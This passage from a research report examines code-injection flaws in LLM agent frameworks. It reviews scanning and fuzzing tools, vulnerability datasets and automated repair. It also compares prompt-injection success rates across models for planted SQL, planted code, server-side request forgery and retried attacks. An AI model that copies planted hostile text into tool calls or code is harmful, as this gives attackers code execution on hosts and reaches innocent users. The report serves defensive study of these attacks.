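If a flaw in a fix would become public within a year with probability d, a year without a report multiplies the odds that the fix is sound by 1/(1 − d). Someone who starts with even odds should end the year about 53 per cent confident that the fix is sound if d is 10 per cent, and about 91 per cent confident if d is 90 per cent.

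The value of d for any of these frameworks is a guess, but it is higher for software that many researchers examine than for a small library that few people know. A project with several recorded bypasses may therefore have been examined more closely than its competitors, and its fixes are not necessarily worse. Langroid's advisories show that somebody tested its sanitiser. A framework with a similar sanitiser and no advisories may not have been tested.

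A lack of CVEs can also result from a project's policy. LlamaIndex exempts its experimental package from CVEs, so new bypasses of the PandasQueryEngine filter would not appear in vulnerability records.

With its May post, Microsoft published a capture-the-flag challenge that invites participants to break into the hotel finder. The challenge uses the vulnerable agent, so it shows how the old validator failed but does not test the new one. Microsoft could test the fix by offering the same agent on the current version of the framework, with a reward for bypassing the validator.

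## Code scans and vulnerability records

Case reports and patch histories cover only the projects someone chose to examine. To learn how common these flaws are, researchers have run analysis tools over the source code of many agent projects or reviewed published vulnerability records. Scans can find unreported flaws, while records usually describe flaws that someone has demonstrated. The studies' counts differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

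### Following data from a model to an evaluator

Most of the scans use taint analysis, a technique much older than language models. The analyst gives the tool a list of sources and a list of sinks. The tool marks every value that comes from a source as tainted and follows the mark through the program, so anything computed from a tainted value becomes tainted too. It reports a path when a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser, a function that makes the value harmless. A much simplified hotel finder contains such a path:

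```
reply = client.chat(messages)
city = reply.arguments["city"]
text = f"lambda x: x.city == '{city}'"
condition = eval(text)
```

Because the reply is tainted, so are the city value taken from it and the filter text that carries that value into eval(). The tool can report this path without running the program or testing a malicious city value.

The analysis cannot follow data through a model, because nothing in the code connects the model's input to its output. *TaintP2X*, a tool that He, Wang and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, therefore starts from the model's output rather than the user's message. Its list of sources has 97 functions through which Python programs call models, and its list of sinks has 236 entries, which cover code, commands, files, databases and network requests. Developers often wrap the model call in a function of their own,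 so TaintP2X also uses a language model to read the surrounding code and add such wrappers to the sources.

The source and the sink are usually in different functions. TaintP2X handles this by working from both ends. Let F be the set of functions that tainted data can reach from a source, and B the set of functions whose inputs can influence a sink. Any complete path has to run through the intersection:

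I = F ∩ B

A function that only prints the model's reply is in F but not B, while one that evaluates a fixed setting is in B but not F. The tool then looks for an unbroken data flow through the functions in I.

A language model reviews the remaining paths and discards those where the prompt is hard-coded, since no outsider can influence the reply, and those where it classifies a sanitiser as effective.

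Agent frameworks often break the path at the tool call, where they look up the requested function by name and call whatever they find, as in `tools[reply.name](**reply.arguments)`. The function that runs depends on the model's reply, so a scanner that only reads the code may be unable to connect the reply to the function. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, consider such indirect calls so common in agents that a complete map of which function calls which is hard to build. An analyst can work around this by treating the arguments of every registered tool as tainted, or by running the agent.

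### From call chains to working prompts

LLMSmith, an early tool, appeared in 2023, and its developers published it at a security conference the following year. It searched frameworks for chains of calls from the functions that application developers use to functions that run code, and it tested finished applications with prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives its early results as 13 flaws in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. Of 51 applications, 17 were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. These figures date from when the field was young, and LangChain, for one, has since replaced the exec() call in its arithmetic component.

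LLMSmith produced many false alarms when Liu and colleagues ran it on the applications they had chosen for their own tool, AgentFuzz. They report that AgentFuzz's precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) was 100 per cent, 33 times that of LLMSmith, so only about 3 per cent of the flaws LLMSmith reported were real.

AgentFuzz avoids false alarms by reporting a flaw only after a prompt has triggered it. This is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for a particular effect. AgentFuzz finds calls to dangerous functions in an agent's code and traces backwards to the functions that lead there. Their names often reveal what the component does, so a language model can use them to write an ordinary request that should make the agent choose that component. AgentFuzz runs the request, records which functions the agent called, and gives the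 request a score:

score = αS + βD − P, where D = x⁻ᵏ

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target. The number x is the shortest distance, in program steps, from those functions to the dangerous call, so D grows as the request gets closer. P rises each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or the same chain of calls, which stops it from repeatedly trying one idea. The weights α and β and the exponent k are settings. If an indirect call leaves a function out of the map of the program, AgentFuzz treats its distance as infinite. D may then fall to zero, but the request can still rank high because of S.

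AgentFuzz rewrites the most promising requests until one reaches the dangerous function. If the program first checks a condition, such as whether the search text contains a certain word, a constraint solver finds an argument that meets it. AgentFuzz then puts this argument into the part of the request that the model had copied into the tool call.

Liu and colleagues explain the method with an example that closely resembles the hotel finder. A popular open-source agent had a tool for searching documents with a permission check. If the search text contained a certain label, the tool passed whatever followed a colon to eval(). The tool's name did not suggest that it ran code. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

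Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 widely used agents available through a web service. They found 34 new flaws in 14 of them, and the flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by the time of publication. Existing approaches had missed 24 of the 34. The count is a minimum, because AgentFuzz reports a flaw only when it finds a prompt that triggers it.

### Thousands of repositories

Tools like AgentFuzz have to run each agent, which takes time and a working installation, so they examine dozens of projects at most. TaintP2X only reads code, so He and colleagues could apply it to thousands. They collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a call to a model and a dangerous function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects. Of these paths, 74 led to code injection or to command injection, where model output ends up in an operating system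 command. He and colleagues count the two together, so at most 74 of the reported paths lead to a Python evaluator.

About 1.6 per cent of the repositories had a reported path, although all of them contained a model call and a dangerous function somewhere. This low rate is a poor guide to how many users are at risk, because one flaw in a popular framework can affect more people than flaws in 75 small projects.

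Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws and fixed five. The rest may be real, since maintainers of small projects often don't answer, but an unanswered report is weaker evidence than a working prompt. When He and colleagues evaluated the tool on the same set of repositories, 36 of its 114 reports were false alarms. Without the checks by a language model, 168 of 263 reports were false. The checks also reduced the number of true findings by 17, from 95 to 78, although the same table records only four missed flaws.

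He and colleagues also tested TaintP2X on 35 published flaws. It found 27, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found seven. Most of TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith comes from database, file and network flaws, which LLMSmith did not look for. Of the 22 code injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. Some of the 35 flaws came from the publications on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, which may have favoured those tools.

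### Two tools from 2026

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool, Agent Audit, that developers run before deployment to check an agent's Python code and configuration files. It scans a program of 22,000 lines in about a second. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a benchmark they had built, with 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of them, including all 19 in the category for injection and remote code execution, and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively, with no false alarms. Because the benchmark tests for patterns that the tool's developers had in mind, the result does not predict how many flaws Agent Audit would find in unfamiliar projects.

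Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, compared their own tool, AgentLens, with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz on two widely used agents and checked the findings by hand. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens found 11 real flaws, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. On the coding assistant Aider, AgentLens found eight, Agent Audit three and AgentFuzz none. Many of Agent Audit's reports on Aider were false alarms, and none of the 30 starting prompts AgentFuzz generated reached a dangerous function. Lv and colleagues had an interest in the outcome and tested only two agents, but the results suggest that a tool's score on its own benchmark, or on agents its developers chose, may not carry over to other agents.

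*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that need several tools. An agent might search the web, download a file, save it and run it, and each step looks reasonable alone. The paper reports 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agents, which together offered 998 tools, and 302 of the flaws needed more than one tool. Code injection accounted for 79 flaws, about 22 per cent. The hostile text came from the user in 53 of those cases and from content the agent had read in the other 26.

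| Tool | What it examined | What it reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Frameworks and 51 applications | 13 flaws in six frameworks; 17 vulnerable applications | About 97 per cent of reports in AgentFuzz's comparison |
| AgentFuzz | 20 applications | 34 flaws in 14 applications | None |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 repositories | 101 paths in 75 projects | 36 of 114 reports |
| Agent Audit | 22 benchmark samples with 42 flaws | 40 of the 42 | 6 of 46 reports |
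| ChainFuzzer | 20 applications | 365 flaws in 19 applications | No overall figure; 17 of 200 sampled tool chains contained a wrong link |

Wu and colleagues found more than ten times as many flaws as Liu and colleagues did in the same number of applications. The two teams chose different applications and counted flaws differently, and ChainFuzzer counts each combination of tools that leads to harm, so the difference does not necessarily mean that agents became less safe. Wu and colleagues also report no confirmations from maintainers.

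Some of the 79 code injection flaws may be in tools designed to run code, and Wu and colleagues do not separate these from flaws in hidden evaluators. The term "code injection" can be used even more loosely. Lv and colleagues list 12 CVEs, six of them labeled code injection, and one of those six concerns project guidelines that led a coding agent to write unsafe SQL.

### A filter assembled inside a framework

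In Semantic Kernel, the model's reply passed through a search function, the function that wrote the filter, and the in-memory collection before reaching eval(). The five tools would probably have had trouble with this path, for different reasons.

TaintP2X would have to trace the data from the model's reply through the indirect call to the search function. If it did, its language model would then have to assess the framework's validator, a step that He and colleagues designed to distinguish working sanitisers from functions that only look like them. In Semantic Kernel's case, the language model would have had to detect that a few attribute names were missing from a blocklist.

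TaintP2X would have no source in the Spring AI and MindsDB cases, because the text comes directly from a user. Ordinary taint analysis, with web requests as its sources, is the right method for those cases.

Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, and Semantic Kernel assembled its filter in one function and evaluated it in another. Because Agent Audit treats every function's parameters as tainted, it might still report the eval() call, but with little emphasis. Findings start with a confidence of 0.90 in functions marked as tools and 0.55 in all others. The tool shows findings below 0.60 only as information and hides those below 0.30. It also multiplies the confidence by 0.20 when it sees the data pass through an isinstance() type check, which validators that walk a syntax tree commonly use. If Agent Audit counted such a check here, the confidence would fall to 0.55 × 0.20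 = 0.11, and the tool would hide the finding.

ChainFuzzer searches the source code of each tool for dangerous calls. A hotel search tool contains none, because eval() is further down, in the framework's storage class. AgentFuzz runs the agent, so in principle a prompt could reach eval() wherever it is. But the application would have to use the in-memory store with an added search argument, and He and colleagues report that AgentFuzz cannot monitor the inside of a framework.

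LLMSmith had the most suitable starting point because it began with a framework's own public functions. According to He and colleagues, both LLMSmith and TaintP2X detected the original flaws in LangChain's LLMMathChain and LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine. Those components send a prompt to a model and run the answer, so the path from reply to evaluator is comparatively short. TaintP2X also detected the later LangChain flaw that ran through the numexpr library, but LLMSmith missed it.

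A much simpler scanner would have flagged the eval() call in Semantic Kernel, since Zhang and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit both report a plain eval() in a tool. But Microsoft's developers already knew about the call and had written a validator for it. A scan helps developers who have forgotten about an evaluator or inherited one, while trying to break the validator is a more useful test for those who believe they have made theirs safe.

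### What the vulnerability records contain

For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) took 230 open-source components from the target list of huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and collected the matching entries from three public vulnerability databases. Removing duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025. Five security researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches to decide whether a language model had to take part in each attack.

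The attacker had to go through a model in 41 of the cases examined, or 1.4 per cent. The LiLCVE dataset also contains 75 flaws in systems built around models that an attacker can exploit without going through the model. Of the 41, 20 involved generated code or expressions that reached an evaluator. Another seven involved generated database queries, seven involved actions by the agent's tools, four involved unsafe display of the model's output, and three involved errors in parsing that output.

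Earlier counts are also low. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and classed 98 as specific to language models. Of those 98, 54 concerned model files, prompt templates and datasets, and unvalidated model output caused 24. Ma and colleagues cite a third dataset, LLMSCBench, in which a model was a necessary step in only 11 of 1,229 entries.

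| Dataset | Vulnerabilities | Those that depend on a model's output or action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| LLMSCBench | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| LiLCVE | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on which projects are counted. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for popular projects that support some stage of a language model's life cycle, such as training, serving or building applications. The huntr list also includes general computing frameworks, whose many ordinary flaws lower the percentage without making any agent safer. The absolute numbers, and the finding that code execution is the largest group of flaws that involve a model, are therefore more useful to a security team that uses an agent framework.

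LiLCVE's count of 20 is not a count of evaluators. MindsDB and Spring AI have evaluators that an attacker can reach without a model, so they would fall outside the 41. Ma and colleagues use the vLLM tool-call parser, which ran eval() on arguments, as an example of a program misusing model output, and it seems to belong in their small group of parsing errors. Semantic Kernel's flaw came too late for the dataset. It would also be hard to classify, because Microsoft's March entry describes an attack without a model and its May post describes one with a model. Under a definition that requires a model, whether the flaw counted would depend on which account the researchers had read.

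Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51.2 per cent, were rated critical. Each flaw accounts for 2.4 percentage points, so a few changed scores would alter this share noticeably. They also compare the share with those for other kinds of vulnerability. The abstract gives the gaps as 15.5 and 30.3 per cent, but the body of the paper gives 28.8 and 35.1, so their size is uncertain. A higher share of critical flaws here is plausible, because running arbitrary code is about the worst thing a flaw can allow.

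### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could fix these flaws. They paired five repair programs with four models and asked each of the 20 pairings to repair the flaws it could handle. A repair succeeded if the software still built, a set of attacks no longer worked, and the ordinary functions still did. The attacks were fixed texts replayed from known demonstrations, so the outcome did not depend on how a live model responded.

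On average, a pairing repaired 25.8 per cent of the flaws that need a model, compared with 36.6 per cent of the 75 that do not. The best, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of 41. Parts of the paper's text reverse the two groups in their examples, but its table of results consistently has the lower average for flaws that need a model. (The table also appears to swap the totals for two models used with the program Aider, which does not affect the overall average.)

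The pairings fixed flaws involving generated code or expressions in 135 of 400 attempts (34 per cent), compared with 66 of 372 (18 per cent) for the other groups of flaws. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because a call to eval() or exec() gives the repair agent an obvious place to start.

The average includes GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that succeeded in only 19 of 193 attempts. Excluding it raises the overall success rate from 26 to 31 per cent. The newest model in the trial, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dates from April 2026, and stronger models would probably do better.

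Of 571 failed attempts, 469 produced a patch. In 219 of these, the program still worked normally but at least one attack still succeeded. In another 120, the patch stopped the attacks but broke something users needed. These two groups make up 72 per cent of the failed attempts that produced a patch. The paper describes this figure as a share of all generated patches, but that share would be about 51 per cent with the 201 successful patches included.

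A repair agent's failed patch for LlamaIndex shows how this happens. One LlamaIndex component ran SQL written by a model, and an attacker could use a particular database command to create files. The agent blocked queries containing that command's keyword, including harmless ones that used the word as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that refuses the action itself. Blocklists of Python attributes have the same weakness as the agent's patch, because they check how an instruction is spelled rather than what it does.

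These repairs are not easy for human developers either. Their patches for flaws that need a model changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for flaws that don't.

The success rate may even be too high, because Ma and colleagues kept an attack as a test only if the official fix blocked it. A patch that copied LlamaIndex's first repair of PandasQueryEngine would therefore pass, even though someone later bypassed that repair. The trial measures whether agents can match the maintainers, whose first fix was inadequate in several frameworks.

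### How records are selected

Bounty programmes strongly influence which flaws become public. Wang and colleagues analysed 529 vulnerabilities, of which 348, almost two thirds, came from huntr. LiLCVE drew its list of components from the same platform. Researchers who want to be paid look where there is a reward, so the records probably underrepresent frameworks that no programme covers. Ma and colleagues argue that components with bounties are important in practice. That is a fair reason to study them, but it does not make them a representative sample.

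Disclosure is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality agreements and incomplete reporting by maintainers keep some flaws out of their data. Companies that build private agents have little reason to publish flaws they have fixed themselves. The scans give a rough idea of how much the records leave out. When they published, Liu and colleagues had CVE numbers for 23 of the 34 flaws they found, and Lv and colleagues had them for 12 of 44. Some of the remaining flaws may receive numbers later, but others may never receive one because a maintainer does not reply or, like LlamaIndex, has a policy of not treating such reports as vulnerabilities.

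Undisclosed flaws make the totals too low. Bounties may make the recorded flaws look more severe than is typical, because researchers earn more for serious findings and have less reason to report minor ones.

Severity scores add another distortion. Under CVSS guidance, analysts scoring a flaw in a library should assume a reasonable worst case, because they cannot know how each application uses the library. The score helps a maintainer decide how quickly to publish a fix, but it is less informative about a particular company's agent, which may run in a locked-down container and accept questions only from staff. Because the scores describe what these flaws can do in an exposed installation, a high share of critical scores can't be used to estimate how many installations are exposed.

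### Records of attacks

The exploitation records for Semantic Kernel's CVE-2026-26030, dated February, March and May 2026, show no attacks. OpenCVE puts the probability of exploitation over the following 30 days below 1 per cent, but this estimate relies mostly on public signals, so it can miss a quiet attack on a private agent. Absence from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is also weak evidence that no attack has happened, because CISA adds an entry only after somebody detects and reports an attack.

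Attackers have exploited a related flaw in Langflow, CVE-2025-3248, which CISA added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025. Langflow had an endpoint for checking developers' code, and the check could execute code sent by anyone, without a login. The attacker did not need a prompt or a model. This makes the flaw much more attractive for mass attacks than Semantic Kernel's, because a script can send the same request to thousands of servers and expect the same result from each vulnerable one.

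Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable services built on language model software and found that 45.6 per cent had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. A few projects, including the model server Ollama and the chat interface Open WebUI, accounted for more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable services. These programs are easy to recognise from outside, but a hotel finder built on Semantic Kernel looks like any other chat window. A survey of this kind would probably miss it, as would an attacker searching the internet for a particular framework.

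## Experiments on whether models pass the attack along

When an attack on an evaluator goes through a model, it works only if the model puts the hostile text into a tool argument or code it writes. A model that always refused to do this would protect even a framework with a useless validator. Researchers measure the danger with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model, or an agent built around it, does what the attacker wanted. Each team decides what counts as an attempt and a success, so rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

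### Planted code in data agents

Data agents answer questions about a database by writing and running SQL queries and often Python. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 3,075 tests covering eight kinds of vulnerability in six of these systems. This is a different team from the one that surveyed exposed services. Four of the agents were open-source, and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google.

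Most of the tests have little to do with evaluators. Some planted false facts so that the agent would report a wrong figure, and others provoked queries that waste time and money. Only two of the 14 attack techniques aim to get hostile text into a generated query or program, and they account for 425 of the tests. In both, an attacker writes SQL, Python or shell commands into a field that outsiders can edit, such as a table cell or a free-text note. When an innocent user later asks a question and the agent reads the field, the model may include the planted text in the query or program it generates.

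Wang and colleagues ran one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four models to see how much the model matters. Each percentage is based on 25 tests.

| Model in DB-GPT | Planted SQL succeeded | Planted code succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% |

Each test is worth four percentage points, so the gap between 24 and 48 per cent is only six tests and could be chance, but the gap between 16 and 68 per cent is too large to be chance. No model did best in both columns, so a developer who switched from DeepSeek to GPT-5.2 to keep out planted code might have let in more planted SQL.

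A success here means any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply. How far the effect spread depended on the agent's design. DB-GPT runs generated code in a container. When it used DeepSeek, 17 of its 150 hijacking tests reached the container but none reached the host. These are probably the successful planted-code tests, which also numbered 17. The other three open-source agents all had effects that reached the host, the network or files outside the permitted folder. DeepAnalyze runs generated code with exec() inside its own process, as LLMMathChain once did. DataInterpreter looked safest overall because it often failed to connect to the database, but it had the largest share of effects that spread this far.

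The Databricks service blocked all 50 attempts with planted SQL or code, and in many failed attacks it cited a policy that it had to follow. This is the study's best evidence that firm instructions help. But the team could test the service only from outside, so they couldn't tell whether the model's refusals or checks in Databricks's own software stopped the attacks. Google's BigQuery agent, which writes only SQL, let through six of 25 attempts.

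### Copying an address into a tool call

Attacking the hotel finder requires less of the model than attacking a data agent, because the attacker supplies the finished text and the model only copies it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tests a ticket-selling chatbot, built for the study, that is closer to the hotel finder. The chatbot's one tool fetches a web address, and the attacker tries to make the model pass along the address of an internal administration page that outsiders cannot open. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The study deliberately leaves out code injection.

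They tried four direct attacks, ten times each, on seven models in April 2026. They also hid an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. They tested this indirect attack with an ordinary system prompt and with a strict one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Direct attacks, ordinary prompt | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, strict prompt |
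|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The strict prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. With Llama, though, the planted review's successes rose from six under the ordinary prompt to ten under the strict one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening the prompt amplified the attack, but they had also added text to the review to get around the list of addresses, which may explain the rise. The list was only an instruction to the model. Enforcing it in the function that fetches the address would have protected all seven models equally.

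The zeros are also uncertain. Even with independent tries, no successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These tries were not independent, because the team ran each set of ten within one conversation, where an early refusal can shape later ones. Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the same prompt was repeated. Success usually also required the assistant to repeat the fetched data to the user. An evaluator runs the expression as soon as the tool call arrives, so this measure could miss calls that would cause harm there.

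### Warnings in the tool description

Because the model reads each tool's description, a developer can put a security warning there. In July 2026, Shi, Fu and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, using servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of the 1,856 tool descriptions they collected, 7 per cent contained security guidance.

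The SpellSmith system reads a tool's name, description and arguments and estimates what could go wrong. It then rewrites the description to state which sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments may carry hostile text, what kinds of flaw could result, and which requests the model should reject. Before each call, the model also reconsiders the user's request and the proposed arguments. SpellSmith does not change the server's code.

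Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts based on 53 real vulnerabilities and ran them with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without a second look | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

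The percentages are consistent with three tries per prompt. Without any defence, 506 of the 792 prompts succeeded at least once. With both defences, only one did.

Warning the model about the wrong flaw worked much better than a general warning and nearly as well as warning it about the right flaw. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model more cautious, which may also lead it to refuse legitimate calls. For example, a hotel-search model warned about quotation marks might refuse to search for hotels in L'Aquila because of the apostrophe. The paper reports no test with harmless requests, and a model that refused every call would have received the best possible score, zero.

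GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 57 per cent baseline probably overstates both the risk with a current model and the room for improvement. Only two of the 53 vulnerabilities were code injection, while 27 involved operating system commands.

### Earlier tests with code interpreters

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* whether models would run plainly malicious code in an attached interpreter. Llama 3 405B complied with 1 per cent of the requests and GPT-4 Turbo with 0.8 per cent. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, reduced compliance to zero. The researchers did not disguise the purpose of the prompts or retry them, and they expected real attackers to find ways past both the model and the filter.

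A year later, Chua's CIRCLE benchmark produced very different results. According to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), it used 1,260 prompts that asked a code interpreter to exhaust the machine's processor, memory or disk. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1 per cent of the risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5 per cent. Refusals were even rarer when the prompt gave a plausible innocent reason.

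The higher compliance probably comes from the type of request, not from models changing so much in a year. A request for a very long calculation looks like ordinary work, so it is harder to recognise as an attack than a request to break out of a sandbox. Refusal depends on how suspicious a request looks, which attackers can partly control.

### Rates from 2026

Some model developers now publish success rates for indirect prompt injection. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no injection test for Gemini. The tests below differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

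| Model | Test | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
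| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the two rows for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes the last two rows in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. They come from a comparison that Anthropic published and that its own model won.

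Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Opus 5 also resisted all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But a model's attack success rate depends heavily on the test. Of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, Sol was the most robust in Gray Swan's test and Luna the least. Attacks on Luna succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time after 15 tries. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the order was reversed, with Luna failing on 2.94 per cent and Sol on 3.77 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks through the chat.

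Tests of coding agents also produced both very low and very high attack success rates. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, yet *CARI* (2026), an October study of hostile text in the output that coding agents receive as they work, reports average success rates above 90 per cent. In that study, attacks succeeded at least once in 15 tries for every combination of model, programming language and attack goal. The two tests used different models and put the hostile text in different places.

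### What retries do to a low rate

If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate per try, p, is 3.1 per cent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 38 per cent after 15 tries. Gray Swan's test measured 20.0 per cent. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 99 per cent after 100 tries, but the measured rate was 63 per cent. The formula overestimates the success rate because p varies between scenarios. Since (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p, a mix of easy and hard scenarios always yields fewer successes than the formula predicts from the average p.

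This is limited comfort for a defender, because an attacker can look for the easy scenarios. A rate of 1 per cent may mean that every hostile text works once in a hundred tries, or that one text in a hundred works every time. In the second case, retrying a text that failed is pointless, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it against every similar agent built on the same model.

Semantic Kernel's code is public, so an attacker can build a similar agent and make many of the attempts on it without contacting the target. Planted text also gets another attempt each time an agent reads it, with no further work by the attacker. If a hotel description has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hijacking the agent on each read, a thousand independent searches give it a 63 per cent chance of working at least once. When the model's output goes to an evaluator, one success is enough, because the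 attacker's program can stay on the host even if the model refuses every other attempt.

The software developer Willison (2026) likewise accepts that training has made injection much harder, but would not deploy a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attack attempts.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how often a model copies hostile text into a filter that a framework then evaluates. DeepAnalyze has an evaluator, but the model writes whole programs for it rather than filters. The ticket assistant has the right kind of tool argument, but its tool only fetches a page. Most of the other tests also use purpose-built agents or scenarios, often with a single tool. An agent with many tools and long instructions might be easier or harder to hijack.

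Microsoft's hotel-finder test comes closest to measuring how often models pass the attack along, but Microsoft reports one success and no rate. Scanners such as *VIPER-MCP* (2026) don't measure a rate either, because they stop at the first prompt that works.

The missing experiment would take little work, because Microsoft's capture-the-flag challenge already contains the vulnerable agent. A team could run it with several current models, put the attack text in the user's message in some runs and in a hotel record in others, and count the tool calls that contain it. Searches for cities with punctuation in their names, such as L'Aquila, would show how many real cities a cautious model rejects. The framework is deterministic, so the team would need to measure only the model's behavior.

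### A layer or a boundary

Wan and colleagues treat refusal as an additional layer of defense and tell developers to build a sandbox first. Microsoft warns that a model is not a security boundary, but it also recommends such a layer. The remaining dispute is over whether a low attack success rate can justify letting the model call a dangerous function.

Shi and colleagues present rewritten descriptions as an alternative to code repairs and call the two approaches comparably effective. The repairs took an average of 204 changed lines in the servers they studied and left four of 41 flaws exploitable. The figures don't support a comparison, because the one for repairs counts flaws that survived, while the one for descriptions counts prompts that got past a model.

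The case for better descriptions is strongest when the operator cannot change the server's code, because a better description takes little effort and helps immediately. It is weak for Semantic Kernel, where upgrading to a new version fixes the problem. A code fix also works with any model, whereas planted code in DB-GPT succeeded 16 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise prioritise checks in the application because these do not depend on the model's compliance. Schneier considers prevention impossible in general but acknowledges rapid progress in specific cases. This evidence supports Microsoft's view of where the boundary belongs.

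Model-level defences can still slow an attack and make it easier to detect. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier for suspicious input, caught 71.4 per cent of indirect injections in its developers' tests and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. If it screened the input to a model that obeyed 4 per cent of attacks, about 1.1 per cent of attacks would get past both. This assumes that the two fail independently, and an attacker who writes text to get past both will succeed more often.

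Wan and colleagues point out that refusals can also serve as an alarm. If an operator locks an account after three refused attacks, an attacker who succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding before the lock. Locking accounts does not protect against planted text, because the refused request comes from an innocent user's account.

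## Filters without evaluation, and isolation

If any model may sometimes copy hostile text into a tool call, the framework has to be safe whatever text arrives. For a filter, the simplest solution is to never run the text as code. Developers whose agents need to run code can restrict what the code can do, or limit what an attacker can reach when a restriction fails.

### A field, an operator and a value

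A structured filter splits a condition into a field, an operator and a value. The framework looks up the field and the operator in lists that the developer controls, and ordinary code makes the comparison. The Paris search then takes a few lines of Python:

```
FIELDS = typing.get_type_hints(Hotel)
OPERATORS = {"==": operator.eq, "<=": operator.le, ">=": operator.ge}

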